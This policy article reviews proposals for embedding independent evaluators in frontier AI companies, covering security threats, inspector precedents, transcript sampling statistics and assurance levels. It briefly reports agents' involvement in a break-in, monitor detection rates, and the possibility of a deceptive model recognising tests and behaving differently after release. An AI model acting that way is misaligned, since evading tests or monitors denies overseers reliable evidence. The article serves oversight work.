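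A fixed period of access is easy to budget for, but evaluators may have to leave just as they find something interesting. Their conclusions also go out of date as the company changes its models and safeguards. Evaluators who stay can check whether a repair still works three months later. But they may also grow too friendly with the people they are assessing, so the paper suggests that colleagues who don't work on site review their findings.

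A developer that decides when each assessment happens can invite evaluators when it expects a good result. A fixed schedule prevents this but gives staff time to make things look better than usual. Unannounced visits let evaluators see how a company normally operates, but they are hard to arrange when every visitor needs vetting, a laptop and a supervisor. Evaluators who are already on site have all three, so they could make spot checks much more easily.

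Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators keep editorial control over what they publish and that developers have only a narrow right to redact sensitive information. Evaluators should say whether a redaction affects their conclusions. The developer should then publish its own response, with a timetable for the recommendations it accepts and reasons for rejecting the others.

The paper also discusses an exit clause, which would let a developer block publication of the findings but not hide that the assessment took place. This might persuade a nervous company to take part. It would also deprive the public of the reports it most needs, although readers could infer from a missing report that the findings were unfavorable.

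Someone also has to act on the findings. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if they have little influence on a company's decisions. Anthropic repaired the monitoring bug quickly, but METR's public account describes no formal procedure to follow if the company had refused. If a named employee were responsible for acting on findings, and the board after that, evaluators would know where to go next. Charnock and colleagues want the worst unresolved cases to go to a government agency, but admit that this may be hard to establish while assessments are voluntary.

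### Security measures and the threats they meet

Developers will accept broad access more readily if they can limit the damage from a leak. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper for RUSI, divides the threats into seven categories: theft of the model, theft of the knowledge needed to rebuild it, tampering with it, bypassing its safeguards, accidental leaks, stolen login details, and access that continues after the work has ended. The paper treats harmful use of the model, such as in a cyberattack, as a possible result of these threats.

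They then rate how much each kind of access adds to each threat. The table shows the combinations they rate as high for five kinds of access.

| What evaluators can do | Threats rated high |
|---|---|
| Send queries and read the answers | Getting round safeguards |
| Read the model's internals | Theft of the model; accidental leaks |
| Change the model's internals | Tampering; getting round safeguards; harmful use; access that continues |
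| See the training data | Theft of knowledge; accidental leaks |
| Use the computing infrastructure | Stolen login details; access that continues |

The ratings reflect specialists' judgement and the published evidence, and the paper calls them indicative. It draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, including some from AI companies, and Google supported the project. The high rating for queries is little reason to restrict evaluators, because any customer can look for jailbreaks. Letting outsiders change a model is most dangerous if they can alter the version that customers use. If they work on a separate copy, the main worry is that someone will steal it after the outsiders have removed its safeguards.

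The measures in the next table come mostly from Charnock and colleagues and Hurel and colleagues.

| Measure | Threat it meets | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting | A spy or someone working for a competitor poses as an evaluator | Takes time, and a developer could use it to exclude critics |
| Company laptops | Attackers steal files or passwords from an evaluator's own computer | The developer may be able to read evaluators' notes |
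| Separate rooms on site | Evaluators see or overhear secrets unrelated to their work | Fewer chance conversations with staff |
| Supervised sessions and activity logs | An evaluator copies data or goes beyond the agreed scope | Staff may speak less freely |
| Checks on what leaves the building | Code, data or notes reach a competitor or an attacker | Evaluators can't consult the evidence while writing elsewhere |
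| Accounts that expire automatically | Someone uses an evaluator's account after the work has ended | Evaluators may lose access before they have finished checking |
| Cooling-off periods | An evaluator takes know-how to a competitor, or goes easy on a possible future employer | Makes evaluators harder to recruit |

Other fields already use many of these measures. In American patent lawsuits, experts may read the other side's source code on a secured computer but cannot take copies away. European Central Bank inspectors work in a lockable room at the bank they are inspecting, with read-only access to its systems.

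Working on site can give evaluators more access and still be safer than working remotely. A remote evaluator needs passwords or digital keys that work over the internet, and stolen keys can remain valid for months. Giving evaluators a copy of the model is riskier still. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the full model ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Researchers who had used it only on Meta's computers would have had no copy to leak.

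An honest evaluator with weak security can be as dangerous as a dishonest one. Hurel and colleagues describe a 2025 attack in which thieves stole login tokens from Drift, a chatbot that many companies had connected to their customer databases, and used the tokens to take large amounts of data. The paper therefore recommends checking evaluators' security before they get access, and managing accounts carefully for every kind of evaluation.

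Evaluators need to keep their test questions and plans private, which is hard to do on a laptop supplied by the developer. They could store these on a separate computer that holds none of the developer's data, or run some tests in secure enclaves.

Controls on files and devices cannot stop evaluators from remembering what they learned. Cooling-off periods address this by restricting where evaluators can work next. Charnock and colleagues cite an American rule that bars certain senior bank examiners, for one year, from taking paid work at a bank they supervised. That rule is a better precedent for keeping evaluators independent than for protecting company secrets, because it covers jobs at the supervised bank, while AI companies worry about evaluators joining a rival.

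### Inspectors in power plants and banks

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency keeps examiners permanently on site at national banks with more than $500 billion in assets. These arrangements show that outsiders can work for years inside companies with dangerous equipment or valuable secrets.

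Nuclear inspections also support the case for continuous assessment. If a nuclear plant, which follows detailed rules and changes fairly slowly, needs inspectors all year round, an AI company that keeps changing its models and safeguards probably does too.

Unlike bank and nuclear inspectors, METR and other embedded evaluators have no legal power. A nuclear plant can't remove its inspectors because it dislikes their report, and the regulator can order it to fix a fault without telling the public. Embedded evaluators may have only publicity to rely on, so the right to publish matters more in AI than in banking or nuclear power.

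Nuclear inspectors and bank examiners have detailed rules to enforce, but AI evaluators still lack agreed ways to check safety claims, as Cotra complained.

### What a clean sample can prove

Suppose evaluators want to know how often a company's agents misbehave. They choose *n* transcripts at random from all the agents' work and find nothing wrong. If a share *p* of all transcripts contains bad behaviour, the chance that every transcript in the sample is clean is

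(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. With any higher rate, a completely clean sample would turn up less than one time in 20. For a large sample, the limit is approximately

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A clean sample of 300 transcripts therefore gives an upper limit of 1%, and 30,000 give 0.01%. Even the larger sample leaves room for rare disasters. If the agents had produced 10 million transcripts, 0.01% would be 1,000 bad ones.

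The limit holds only if the sample is random. Suppose 2,000 of a company's 100,000 transcripts are bad. A random sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 99.8% of the time. But if the company picks the sample, it can hand over 300 clean transcripts, or 30,000, because it has 98,000 to choose from. Evaluators would see the same clean sample whether the true rate of bad transcripts was 2% or zero, so they could not set any useful limit on that rate.

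Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) distinguishes having access from having evidence. Evaluators could have a desk, a company laptop and 30,000 transcripts and still not know how often the agents misbehave.

This can happen even when the developer is honest. OpenAI found its first set of Hugging Face transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in, so they could not show how common such behaviour was. Records can also be incomplete. Charnock and colleagues report that about 10% of the agents' activity in that investigation was missing from the transcripts, because their computing environments had reset or their runs had ended early. If 10% of a company's transcripts were missing and evaluators found nothing in 300 drawn at random from the rest, the upper limit on the share of bad transcripts would be 10.9% instead of 1%, since every missing transcript might be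 bad.

Evaluators can avoid most of these problems by drawing the sample themselves. The developer gives them a numbered list of every run, the evaluators generate random numbers, and the developer hands over the matching transcripts. The evaluators then check the list against another source, such as records of computing use, much as the Hugging Face investigators checked their transcripts against the message board.

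The formula also assumes that whoever reads a transcript will notice any bad behaviour. If the reader catches only a share *s* of it, the limit rises to about 3/(*sn*). Charnock and colleagues cite a METR study in which automated monitors caught 52% of bad behaviour on average, and 80% when they could also read the model's reasoning. At those rates, 300 transcripts with none flagged would give limits of about 1.9% and 1.25%. Access to the reasoning would lower the limit about as much as reading 50% more transcripts.

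A random sample of tests still may not show how a model behaves in ordinary use. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model capable of deception could recognise a test, behave well and act differently after release. Evaluators therefore also need transcripts from everyday work. Transcripts from inside the company are easier to share than customers' conversations because fewer contain outsiders' private information.

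### Minimum conditions and levels of assurance

On 18 September 2026, a network of outside evaluators published a letter with conditions for credible embedded evaluation. More than 100 people had signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. It asks for at least the following:

1. AI companies don't own or govern the evaluators, have no other significant business with them and don't pay them according to what they find. Evaluators keep editorial control, and disclose and reduce conflicts of interest.
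2. Companies host several organisations with different expertise and let them say where they disagree.
3. Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms, and speak directly to the company's board. Companies have limited time to request redactions, and only to protect critical interests such as privacy, security and intellectual property.
4. Companies don't retaliate over unflattering findings, and evaluators have funding that will continue after a harsh report.
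5. Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do comparable work, including private conversations with staff.

These conditions closely match the GovAI recommendations, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because Markus Anderljung and Stephen Casper signed the letter and also co-wrote both the GovAI paper and Brundage and colleagues' January paper on auditing.

The letter recommends the Forum's earlier standard, AEF-1, as one way to implement such conditions. Transluce's *Governance*, a list of its policy work, describes AEF-1 as a standard and checklist for independent evaluations and dates it to 4 December 2025. METR, Transluce and the biosecurity group SecureBio were among the standard's early users. A shared checklist makes it easier to compare assessments and notice a missing safeguard.

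In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that AEF-1 makes evaluators look more independent than they are. According to Bak-Coleman, its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, it is too lenient about family and friends, and an evaluator's donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The Forum could fix much of this by adding questions to the checklist.

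Bak-Coleman's objection about future access is harder to answer, because disclosing that an evaluator hopes to be invited back doesn't remove the pressure to be gentle. Transluce, which founded and chairs the Forum, is itself in this position as one of OpenAI's assessors.

Evaluators' independence is a separate question from how much their work can establish. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. AAL-1 corresponds to current best practice, and they recommend it as a baseline for the most capable AI systems generally. Auditors at this level still rely heavily on what the company tells them, and their conclusions are mostly limited to a particular system.

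AAL-2 is the near-term goal for the leading companies. At this level, auditors see more private information, take less on trust and look at the company as a whole. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company. In January 2026, the authors considered both AAL-3 and AAL-4 out of reach.

The levels would help readers interpret a clean sample. If auditors rely on the company's claim that its list of transcripts is complete, the 3/*n* limit is only as reliable as that claim. At AAL-4, auditors could detect a significant omission. The authors also want audits to state the conditions under which their conclusions hold, and the conclusions to lapse when those conditions change, such as when the company replaces the audited version of a model.

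### What access costs

Hosting evaluators takes up the time of engineers, lawyers and security staff. Charnock and colleagues say that much of this work is like bringing in a new employee, and that standard contracts and a single contact person would reduce it. They expect the benefits to far exceed the costs. They don't calculate either, but they quote OpenAI's statement that it "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research" because of the Hugging Face incident. Preventing one such incident could pay for years of visits, though nobody can know in advance whether an assessment will do so.

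The shortage of qualified evaluators may be harder to overcome. Apollo assigned six people to its OpenAI pilot. If five developers each hosted two teams of that size all year, they would need 60 specialists, and rotating them to keep them independent would take even more people. Evaluation organisations like Apollo also test models before release and do their own research. Excluding everyone who has worked at an AI company would worsen the shortage, so Charnock and colleagues prefer to disclose and manage such ties.

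Evaluators also depend on developers' goodwill. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, accepts that outside assessments can confirm a developer's claims, apply independent methods and add expertise. But it recommends them "where appropriate", and because the system is voluntary, the developer decides when that is.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes an independent body to accredit and fund evaluators. It says that safety claims rely entirely on tests by companies or by assessors the companies chose. This is largely true of work that needs inside access, but slightly exaggerated overall, since researchers also test released models without permission. Brundage and colleagues suggest standard terms to stop companies from seeking out a lenient auditor, and a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw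 accreditation.

Independent funding would protect an evaluator's income after a harsh report, and accreditation would make it harder for a company to hire someone unqualified. But unless a law requires access, a developer can still turn away an accredited, well-funded team.
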